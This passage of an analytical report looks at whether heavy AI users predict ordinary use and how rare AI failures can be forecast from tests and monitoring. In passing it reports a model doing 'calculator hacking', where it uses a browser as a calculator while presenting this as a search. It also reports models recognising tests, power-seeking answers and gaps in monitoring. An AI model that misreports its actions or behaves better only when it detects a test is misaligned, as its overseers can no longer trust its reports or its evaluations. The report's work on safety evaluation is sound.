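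Whether an overhang exists probably depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes its agents' performance as uneven. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI models useful. Engineers who still watch every training run in person may be giving the agent too little latitude, but letting it design the next evaluation alone probably gives it too much.

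## Does today's heaviest use become tomorrow's ordinary use?

If models can already handle more than most people ask of them, the people who ask the most may show what everyone else will do later. Stated exactly, the claim is that the median at some later date will reach the level that the upper tail has now:

Q₅₀(t + L) = Q₉₉(t)

Here Q₅₀ and Q₉₉ are the median and the 99th percentile, t is today's date and L is the lag.

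The claim means little without a value for the lag L, because a median that keeps growing will eventually pass any fixed level. L also has to be fairly stable. If ordinary users take one year to reach the tail's 2025 level but five years to reach its 2026 level, the tail can't be used to predict when they will reach a given level.

An analyst can test whether the heaviest use predicts later ordinary use by splitting the record into an early and a later part. They use the early part to estimate the lag, by shifting the tail's curve forward in time until it matches the median's as closely as possible. They then fix the lag, the percentile and the definition of a user, and forecast each later month's median from the tail's value one lag earlier. For comparison, they also extrapolate the median's own past growth, using only the data available at the time. If the tail's forecasts are no more accurate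 than this extrapolation, the tail adds nothing to the forecast of ordinary use.

When growth is steady, predicting typical use from the tail gives the same answer as extrapolating the median, so the data can't show which method is better. Suppose the tail is four times the median and both double every year. The median lags the tail by two years, and both methods predict that it will quadruple in that time. The predictions differ only when the pace changes. If the lag is instead six months and the tail speeds up in March, the median should speed up in September, which extrapolating its past growth would miss.

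### Lead users

The best-developed argument for watching heavy users comes from marketing. In *Lead Users*, Eric von Hippel (1986) argued that most customers cannot accurately judge what they will need from a very new kind of product because they have never used one. He proposed studying lead users, who already have needs that most of the market will have months or years later and who stand to gain a lot from a solution.

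Urban and von Hippel (1986), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, tried this on software for designing printed circuit boards. Manufacturers were packing components more densely, so Urban and von Hippel looked for firms that already designed dense boards and had strong reasons to want better software. They classified 38 of 136 respondents as lead users. Of those, 87% had built their own design system, compared with 1% of the others.

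Experts from five lead-user firms then specified the best system they could, using only features that at least one of them had already built. When Urban and von Hippel surveyed users, 78.6% ranked this design first, ahead of their current system, the best system on the market and a specialised system for curved boards. Both lead users and ordinary users preferred it.

The curved-board system also came from a lead user, but only 6.5% of respondents ranked it first. It was useful for boards that had to fit oddly shaped spaces, such as the inside of a telephone handset, and few respondents seemed to need that. So even a firm that is ahead of the market can have some needs that are just unusual.

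Urban and von Hippel suggested some ways to tell these cases apart. A lead user's need is more likely to spread if ordinary users judge products by the same criteria as lead users, and if people with more expertise tend to like the new product more. If experts disagree about the product, the need may never spread beyond some of them. For coding agents, an analyst could check whether experienced users in general run agents for longer, or only those with one kind of job.

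Franke, von Hippel and Schreier (2005) later tested the two conditions separately in *Finding commercially attractive user innovations*, a survey of 456 kite surfers, many of whom had ideas for better equipment. They measured how far ahead of the trend each surfer was by the height, duration and difficulty of their jumps, and used a questionnaire to measure how much each expected to gain from better equipment. Surfers who scored higher on either measure were more likely to innovate, but only being ahead of the trend was associated with more commercially attractive ideas.

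The two traits were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.14. This makes it hard to identify lead users by their usage. Someone who runs agents all day presumably gains a lot from them, but that doesn't show that other people will later have the same need.

The evidence for the theory is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Urban and von Hippel asked about preferences on paper, and Franke and colleagues relied on six experts, who agreed only slightly more often than chance about which innovations were outstanding. Neither study followed a product into the market. A 2002 comparison of projects at the manufacturer 3M also favoured ideas from lead users, but Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016), in *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method*, noted that many researchers had cited the comparison and none seemed to have re-examined it thoroughly.

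Even if the theory is right, it predicts what people will want, not how much they will use it. Most people may eventually want an agent that can work overnight, yet never run three of them around the clock.

### OpenAI's staff as a preview

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* calls the company's research on its own staff a "leading indicator" of what agentic work can look like inside an "AI-native organization". On 11 June 2026, the median employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours, compared with about 71 hours a day at the 99th percentile, equivalent to three agents running nonstop.

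Some evidence suggests that other organisations are following OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues report that organisations outside OpenAI used Codex in June 2026 much as OpenAI had in the second half of 2025, when its engineers relied on agents and most of its other departments did not. That implies a lag of roughly 6 to 11 months. By March 2026, the average OpenAI engineer was producing more than 90% of their output tokens with Codex. At the same lag, the average engineer elsewhere should reach that level between about September 2026 and February 2027.

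But simply extrapolating outside engineers' own trend gives nearly the same prediction. The average outside engineer's share was 26.8% in June, five times what it was at the start of the year. At that rate it would pass 90% around October. So if outside engineers do reach 90% on schedule, that would not show that the staff data had improved the prediction.

OpenAI's departments are a clearer case of late adopters catching up. In January 2026, engineers were already producing more than half of their output with Codex, while legal and recruiting staff produced almost none of theirs that way. Those two departments reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. They had been at least three months behind the engineers.

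OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting feedback as part of a company-wide effort to get staff using Codex. Employees have no usage limits, they share techniques, and much of their work is closely related to the systems they use. A company that pays for each token may never find 71 hours a day worthwhile, and an employee whose work involves few long computer tasks may not have any use for those hours.

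Even at OpenAI, free access and training do not make everyone a heavy user. Employees work under much the same conditions, yet the 99th percentile is 71 hours, 28 times the median of 2.5. Some of that gap is presumably due to differences in their jobs. It is therefore more plausible that ordinary users elsewhere will reach the staff median than the 99th percentile.

Outside OpenAI, what counts as "ordinary" use also depends on which users are included. The running-time figures cover only accounts that were active on the day measured. In June, 17.3% of organisational users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with less than 1% of individual users. If the percentiles included all these users, the median running time would be zero until at least half of them used Codex on the same day.

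An experiment could show how much of the heaviest use comes from favourable conditions and how much from unusual needs. Urban and von Hippel suggested that companies might create lead users by placing people in conditions that resemble the future. OpenAI could give randomly chosen customers unlimited use and the training its staff receive, and compare them with similar customers who got neither. If median running time in the first group rose towards 2.5 hours, cost and lack of training would explain much of the difference between staff and outsiders.

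### Hours and per cent

The growth rates complicate the idea that everyone else is following the heaviest users. Among OpenAI staff, use at the 99th percentile rose by nearly 88% between 7 April and 11 June, but use at lower percentiles grew proportionally faster. Outside OpenAI, the 99th percentile rose by about 25% for organisational users and 50% for individuals over the study period.

The heaviest outside users therefore fell further behind the heaviest staff users, while the ratio between the heaviest and lower-ranked staff users shrank. There could still be a fixed lag, because outsiders might be repeating an earlier, slower phase of growth at OpenAI. Checking that would require staff running times from 2025.

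If the staff median was among the percentiles that grew faster than 88%, it must have been below about 1.3 hours in April. The table's figure of one hour is an assumption.

| Staff running time per day | 7 April | 11 June | Gain | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (April value assumed) | 1 hour | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 150% |
| 99th percentile | 38 hours | 71 hours | 33 hours | 88% |

The 99th percentile gained 22 times as many hours, but the median grew faster in per cent.

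The forecast depends heavily on whether growth is measured in hours added or as a multiple. The median would take about eight years to reach 71 hours if it kept adding 1.5 hours every 65 days, but about eight months if it kept multiplying by 2.5 over the same interval. Nine weeks of data can't show which pattern will continue.

We also can't run the lag test on these figures. The 99th percentile was already at 38 hours in April, and the median had reached only 2.5 hours by June. Because the median has not yet reached any level the tail had during those weeks, the figures show only that the lag is longer than about two months.

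### Are the leading firms pulling away?

OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) ranks the company's enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user. It calls the top 10% "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms". In January 2026, frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, and by June, 8.3 times as many.

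Because firms are re-ranked every month, the frontier firms in June may not be the same ones as in January. Suppose a different tenth of firms has a big project each month and generates 8.3 times as many tokens per user as the rest. This method would show an 8.3-fold gap every month, even though after ten months every firm had generated the same total.

OpenAI ranked firms the same way in both months, so re-ranking alone does not explain the rise. Usage within a single month became much more unequal. This could be because some firms pulled ahead and stayed there, or because big projects now use far more tokens and different firms run them in different months. Codex's running-time percentiles can't distinguish between these explanations either, because they describe whoever was near the top on a given day.

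A better analysis would follow January's top firms and measure the gap only from March onwards, to limit regression to the mean. The most useful figure for the forecasting claim would be the share of January's typical firms that reached January's frontier level by June.

Token counts also exaggerate differences in work done. By June, Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output. OpenAI notes that agents typically generate more output because they carry out longer tasks with more steps. A firm that moved the same job from ChatGPT to Codex could therefore rise in the ranking without getting more done. If the gap mostly reflects who has switched to agents, it could close quickly, as it did between OpenAI's departments.

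OpenAI's earlier editions do not extend the series backwards, because the measure changed. In December 2025, *The state of enterprise AI* reported that frontier firms sent twice as many messages per seat. The next edition, *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, switched to tokens per worker and defined frontier firms as those at the 95th percentile. By that measure, the gap grew from 2 times in April 2025 to 3.5 times a year later.

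The figures 2, 2.6, 3.5 and 8.3 measure different things, although they would look like a smooth acceleration on one chart. In a Pareto distribution with α = 2, for example, the 95th percentile is 3.2 times the median, while the average of the top 10% is 4.5 times the median. Switching from the first measure to the second would therefore raise the gap by about 40% with no change in the data.

### Are the followers catching up?

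Some users who were behind have clearly caught up on measures with a ceiling, such as the share of output that comes from agents. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff could close most of the gap with its engineers because no one's share can exceed 100%. Running time and token use have no such limit, and typical firms are falling behind on token use.

The enterprise figures allow a rough estimate of how far behind they are. OpenAI reports that typical firms' token use grew between 1.9 and 2.8 times over the past year, depending on the industry. If a typical firm's use grows by a factor of g each year, and frontier firms are ahead by a factor of R, the time it needs to reach their current level is

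ln R / ln g years

This gives a lag of about 11 to 18 months for January's gap of 2.6 and about 25 to 40 months for June's gap of 8.3. The estimated lag more than doubled in five months, whatever growth rate one assumes. The forecasting claim depends on a stable lag, so the increase counts against it unless typical firms speed up later.

To keep following frontier firms at a fixed lag, typical firms would have to increase their use much faster than before. If typical firms' use grew evenly over the year, frontier firms' use must have risen four- to fivefold between January and June. With a lag of 11 to 18 months, typical firms would have to repeat that rise in a five-month period starting between December 2026 and July 2027. At their past growth rate, their use would rise only about 30–50% in five months. These forecasts differ enough to be tested against each other with OpenAI's 2027 data,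 provided that OpenAI keeps the same definitions.

Past accelerations in AI use seem to have reached early and late adopters at about the same time. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) grouped ChatGPT Enterprise customers by when they had adopted it. Total output tokens rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly fourfold among firms that had adopted by June 2025. Growth sped up in every group in early 2026, whereas it should have sped up first in the older groups if later adopters were retracing their path.

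Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affected customers broadly, perhaps a better model or a new feature. Such a change can raise heavy and ordinary use together, so the heaviest use would give no advance warning. The evidence is not decisive, because early adopters are not always heavy users, and a few very active firms could account for most of each group's total.

Firms that have not yet adopted AI may never need as many tokens per user as current adopters, because they tend to be smaller and may do less technical work. Among American public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees and revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with 424 employees and $210 million for the median non-adopter. Adopters also spent far more on research and development.

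Newer data show that business use is growing, but not which users account for the growth. OpenAI reported in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) that business users sent three times as many requests to large reasoning models as they had seven months earlier. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active user between 20 April and 22 November, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold.

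These are averages, which a few heavy users can raise on their own, so they don't show that the median user has moved.

In the same research, OpenAI tested benchmark gains as another leading indicator. Across 19 kinds of department, it compared how much GPT-5.6 had improved on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, with how fast the share of requests going to frontier models had grown. The correlation was 0.34. In a sample this small, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so benchmark gains are not yet a proven predictor of ordinary use either.

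## Can rare AI failures be forecast from smaller samples?

Forecasts of ordinary use can at least start from how heavy users already behave. But a company may have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has seen a rare failure, based on a test far smaller than the model's use after release.

If a failure occurs once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of containing one, while a billion queries will produce about 1,000 failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that events developers never observed are likely to become prominent after release.

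Small tests also make reliable models hard to tell apart. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compared models that were all more than 99.9% accurate and found that their estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. One of them, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, failed about 0.025% of the time. It would make no errors on a 1,000-question test about 78% of the time.

### What a clean test rules out

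If each query has the same chance p of failing, and queries are independent, the chance of no failures in n queries is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1−p) is very close to −p, so p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, showing 99% reliability takes about 300 successes in a row.

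| Queries tested without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be zero. But to rule out a one-in-a-billion failure this way, a developer would need to test three billion queries, three times the amount of use in which one such failure would be expected.

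The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If an automated grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Similar queries also weaken the bound. If a test uses ten versions of each of 100 questions, and all versions of a question succeed or fail together, it has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3% instead of 0.3%.

### Three kinds of tail

The rule of three uses only whether each query failed. If each query also has a score for how close it came to failing, the highest scores show how quickly the scores rise as queries become rarer. Extreme value theory describes how such high values behave. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from shorter records.

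For most kinds of data, the average of a large sample tends towards a normal distribution. A similar theorem applies to the maximum of a large sample. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum settles down as the sample grows, it approaches one of three families. Normal and exponential data lead to the Gumbel family. Data with power-law tails, such as Pareto data, lead to the Fréchet family. Many kinds of data with an upper bound, such as numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, lead to the reverse Weibull family.

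Keeping only the maximum of each sample throws away most of the useful data, so analysts often choose a high threshold u and study everything above it. If the threshold is high enough, the chance that an observation above u exceeds it by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalised Pareto law. σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ determines the type of tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ, in the earlier notation for the Pareto distribution. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no observation can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

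In this invented example, one turn in 1,000 lasts longer than 45 minutes, and σ is 10 minutes.

| Shape ξ | Family | Length that one turn in 10,000 exceeds | Length that one turn in a million exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Reverse Weibull | 59 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 0 | Gumbel | 68 minutes | 114 minutes |
| 0.5 | Fréchet | 88 minutes | 11 hours |

The shape makes a modest difference just above the threshold and an enormous one further out, but it is hard to estimate. With k independent observations above the threshold, the standard error of the usual estimate is about (1+ξ)/√k. If the true shape is zero and k is 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.6, which covers every shape value in the table. With 1,000 observations, it runs from about −0.06 to 0.06.

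### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a test can produce no failures even when some of its queries have, for example, a one-in-10,000 chance of an unsafe answer. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it shows a given unwanted behaviour.

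They turned each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, 1% gives −1.5, 50% gives 0.4 and 90% gives 2.3. The score has no upper or lower limit, and any score converts back to a probability between 0% and 100%, so extending a trend in scores can't produce a forecast above 100%.

Jones and colleagues assumed that the highest scores have a Gumbel-type tail, which means they did not have to estimate ξ. In that case, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), falls in a straight line:

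ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They ranked the test queries and fitted this line to the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top score stands for roughly one query in 1,000 and the tenth for one in 100. Extending the line to one query in n gives the forecast for the worst of n queries:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

In a hypothetical test, the line passes through a score of −2.0 at one query in 100 and −1.5 at one in 1,000, so the score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in rarity. Extending the line gives a score of −0.5 at one in 100,000. Converting the scores back to probabilities gives the worst of 1,000 queries about a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 100,000 a 19% chance.

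Jones and colleagues justified expecting a Gumbel tail mainly by analogy. A model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers train it for longer, and they likened searching more queries for the worst one to searching longer for a better model. They offered this as intuition, so the case for the straight line depends on how well it forecasts.

To test the forecasting method, the researchers used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and another model wrote 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and their base models. They usually measured the probability of one specified answer, because it can be calculated from the model's word probabilities without repeated sampling.

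The comparison method, called log-normal, fits a bell curve to all the test scores and calculates how high the maximum should be. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
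| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method's forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within one order of magnitude of the actual value 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, while the log-normal method underestimated it in 72%, usually by a larger margin. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

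The method is usually useful, with 72% of forecasts within a factor of ten, but its average error is 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is likely to cause one, so looking only at the worst query can understate the risk. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 20,000 chance of eliciting a failure, at least one failure is more than 99% likely.

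### Why measuring the tail directly worked better

Ordinary queries mostly determine the mean and standard deviation of a fitted bell curve, but they provide little information about the worst queries. If the true tail is exponential, the bell curve drops too quickly and increasingly underestimates the extremes.

As expected, more data helped the tail method much more than the log-normal one. When the test grew from 100 queries to 1,000, the average error for the worst query fell by 0.68 orders of magnitude with the tail method but only 0.08 with the log-normal method. This suggests that the log-normal method's main problem was assuming the wrong distribution shape rather than having too little data.

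This is better evidence for reading the tail than the Claude Code chart. Jones and colleagues specified the quantity they were predicting and tested their forecasts on queries not used in the fit. Their tail also measures closeness to the failure itself, whereas a long turn may have nothing to do with harm.

The results do not show that tail methods are always more accurate. The log-normal method is only one way to use all the data, and a more flexible curve might forecast better. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions and measured how often it chose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as options that increased its own power. The tail method was more accurate on single questions, but the two methods had similar errors when they combined answers to ten questions.

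Ten scores are also too few to estimate the slope precisely. In the invented test, they can't rule out a slope 40% lower or higher, which would change the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries from 19% to about 9% or 33%. Forecasting for more queries adds to the uncertainty. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million.

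### Measuring small probabilities

The probability of one specified answer is a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful answer, since a model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with repeated sampling. They drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries per question and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability of eliciting the keyword would exceed 50%. But measuring rare behaviours this way takes many samples, because a one-in-10,000 behaviour appears only about once in 10,000 answers.

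Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They sampled answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure.

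Researchers tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful questions. Their estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per question generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Their ordinary samples show that testing each question once can miss most of the questions a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave one answer to each. When it gave 10,000 answers to each, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, another open-weight model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

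Counting questions with at least one harmful answer magnifies grading mistakes, as it did when counting Codex users with at least one large task. An automated judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of questions with only safe answers as having a harmful one. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because it flagged far fewer questions for Olmo-3-7B. If it made mistakes equally often for every model, those mistakes can't explain most of Llama's 74%.

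Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to get around safety training. The estimated elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. In one case it rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19% for the worst rewording. Part of that gap comes from picking the highest of 25 values, but testing one version of a question still reveals little about the others.

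Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded questions and accurately predicted the worst results in the other 70%. This was a much easier test than Jones and colleagues' test. The second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and because the split was random, versions of the same question almost certainly fell into both groups. The study's main contribution is a more efficient way to measure the scores, which the tail method can extrapolate.

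### When the forecast is too low

The tail method did worse in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real prompts from WildChat that the dataset marks as toxic. The unwanted behaviour was a reply that began with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest elicitation probability for all eleven models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

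In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts of the worst of 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). The example was chosen to show a large error, but 8 of the 40 sets of prompts had larger underestimates.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three main sources, including chance in the top scores and curvature in the tail. Chance makes a forecast based on ten scores slightly too high on average, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. If the true tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low.

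The most dangerous source of forecast error is a rare kind of query that the test doesn't contain. If one query in 10,000 is of an especially risky kind, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it, while 100,000 queries in use will contain about ten. A straight line fitted to the test results then describes only the less dangerous queries. Fitting the full generalised Pareto law instead would not help, because it would use the same test data.

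This could also explain why the two studies disagree. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries for a given question from one set of instructions, so the queries were probably fairly alike. WildChat's prompts come from many people with different purposes, so a small sample is more likely to miss some of those purposes.

A forecast can be too high or too low depending on how many prompts are tested. In a related analysis of one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum used a test set of prompts to forecast the probability of an offensive first word on the worst prompt in a set ten times as large. On average, the forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000, so a developer can't correct every forecast by multiplying it by the same safety factor.

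They propose training the model until its worst results follow the line. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the highest risk. But training against a score can make the score less trustworthy, since a model might learn to misbehave in ways the score doesn't measure. They checked for one such problem, passwords that leaked later in the reply, and found none in the trained models.

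### When the queries change

All these forecasts depend on the queries used for testing. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by creating an artificial distribution of prompts and estimating how often they cause extremely long or repetitive answers. The method finds the worst tenth of the prompts, generates more like them, and repeats this with the new set. After three rounds, it reaches the worst one in 1,000. The estimates differed greatly between models and between prompt distributions. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are for controlled comparisons, not estimates of how often people will see the behaviour.

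Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference while their one-in-n risks are arbitrarily far apart, if n is large enough. For example, if two queries in every million are of a new and dangerous kind, the median and average hardly change, but those two queries determine the worst result. So a tail forecast may no longer hold even if this month's typical usage matches last month's.

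OpenAI has tested how well older conversations predict more common failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and replaced the last reply with one written by a new model. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies with the rates after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 models.

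The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much bigger. It involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation.

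This is encouraging evidence that changes in what users ask don't always ruin a forecast. But forecasts from WildChat conversations, collected in 2023 and 2024, were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for those from recent ChatGPT conversations. The simulation was also no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, though it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

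None of this tests the rarest failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Adversaries, agents and updates

Adversaries make the problem worse by learning from the model's answers. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt, but in practice, people who find out which requests come closest to working will send more of them and may share them. The queries become riskier as attackers target the model's weaknesses, so a forecast could be too low even if it was right about every kind of query in the test.

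Queries also may not fail independently. If a million independent queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. If failures instead come in bursts of 100, because many users copied the same template or one agent repeated the same mistake, the average number of failures is still one, but the chance of seeing any falls to about 1%. Most tests of that size would then find no failures, and a few would find 100 or more.

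Agents often break the independence assumption because each step depends on earlier ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing the next n independent tasks without failure, and excludes agents for this reason. A developer could treat a whole agent run as one trial, but runs take longer and cost more than queries, so the test would include fewer trials.

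A model's behaviour can also change while it is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates within a single ChatGPT model's lifetime was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions or changes in what people asked could explain some of this variation. A clean record from before an update is weak evidence of how the model will behave afterwards, unless the update didn't affect the relevant behaviour.

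A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled as tests about 5% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests. If a model behaves better in tests it can recognise, a bound calculated from those tests with the rule of three doesn't apply to its behaviour in use.

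### What monitoring after release can miss

Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems because the queries come from actual users, but even a very large sample can miss rare actions. Anthropic's February study scored nearly a million tool calls. By the rule of three, a kind of action that never appeared in that sample could still make up about three in every million.

The study judged 0.8% of actions irreversible, but that figure is not an accident rate. It includes actions such as emailing a customer, and most such emails are harmless. The risk scores run from 1, meaning nothing would follow if the action went wrong, to 10, meaning it could cause substantial harm. They don't measure how close an action came to failing. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, so extrapolating from the highest scores would not give the probability of an accident.

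Anthropic also couldn't reliably separate real actions from security tests, so more testing by customers would raise its count of high-risk actions even if real use were no more dangerous. It could see each tool call with its surrounding context but couldn't link calls into complete runs, so it could miss harm that builds up over several ordinary-looking steps.

The published scores are averages for groups of similar actions, so they can hide a rare high score. If 999 actions in a group score 1 and one scores 10, the average is 1.009. The privacy rule that drops groups with few customers can also remove the observations needed to forecast the tail.

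If a filter removed the ten highest scores from the invented test of 1,000 queries, an analyst who didn't know about the filter would fit the line to the next ten. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would then drop from 19% to about 0.3%. Anthropic's filter removes small groups rather than the riskiest ones, so the effect would depend on how often the small groups are also the riskiest.

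A company could avoid this by fitting a line to the tail of its unfiltered records and publishing only that line, the number of observations used to fit it, and the share of actions that the privacy rules removed. Jones and colleagues suggest continually tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and updating the forecast. A rise in that probability could give warning before a failure happens, whereas a count of harmful actions can rise only afterwards.

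## What does epidemiology teach about extreme cases and averages?

A company that tracks its riskiest conversations still has to decide how much attention to give ordinary ones. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, similarly have to decide how to divide their attention between the people at highest risk and everyone else.

### Many people at small risk

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that a large group at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small group at high risk. The number of cases in a group is its size multiplied by its members' average risk. If high-risk people make up 1% of a population, they must be, on average, 99 times as likely to fall ill as everyone else to account for half the cases.

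One of Rose's examples was Down's syndrome, which is more common among babies of older mothers. This table applies his figures to 100,000 births.

| Mother's age | Risk per 1,000 births | Births | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.7 | 78,000 | 55 |
| 30–34 | 1.3 | 16,000 | 21 |
| 35–39 | 3.7 | 5,000 | 19 |
| 40 and over | 14 | 1,000 | 14 |

Mothers aged 40 or over had about 20 times the risk of mothers under 30. But the younger group had 78 times as many births, so it accounted for half the cases, while the older group accounted for only 13%.

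These shares depend on the mix of ages as well as the risks. If women of 40 and over had 5% of the births instead of 1%, and women under 30 had correspondingly fewer, the oldest group would have 44% of the cases, more than any other.

Knowing who is at high risk also helps less in predicting individual outcomes than one might expect. Rose cited a British project that followed men for five years. The 2% who had both early signs of heart disease and other risk factors suffered 12% of the heart attacks, but 78% of that group had no heart attack. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed people for 29 years and found that most people at high risk did not develop dementia, and that most cases arose among people at normal risk.

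Some diseases do not fit Rose's pattern. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, which compares ways of reducing smoking, notes that targeting high-risk people can be more efficient when they account for many of the cases.

Rose's arithmetic also applies to coding agents. The longest 0.1% of turns would cause half of all accidents only if they were 999 times as likely to cause one as the rest. If they were 100 times as likely, they would cause about 9%. A 45-minute turn is 60 times as long as Claude Code's median turn, so unless risk rises much faster than running time, shorter turns will cause most of the accidents. Shorter turns may not cause most of the harm, though, because an agent that works unsupervised for an hour might do more damage when it goes wrong.

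### When the average predicts the tail

Rose distinguished between asking why one person has high blood pressure and why it is common in a population. He compared middle-aged civil servants in London with Kenyan nomads. High blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads, and the whole distribution of blood pressure was higher in London. Rose attributed the difference to influences that acted on the whole population.

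In *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990), Rose and Simon Day looked for the same pattern in 52 populations from 32 countries. They used data from Intersalt, an international study of blood pressure in adults. For each of four traits, they compared each population's mean with the share of its people above a fixed threshold.

| Trait | Threshold for a high value | Correlation between the mean and the share above the threshold |
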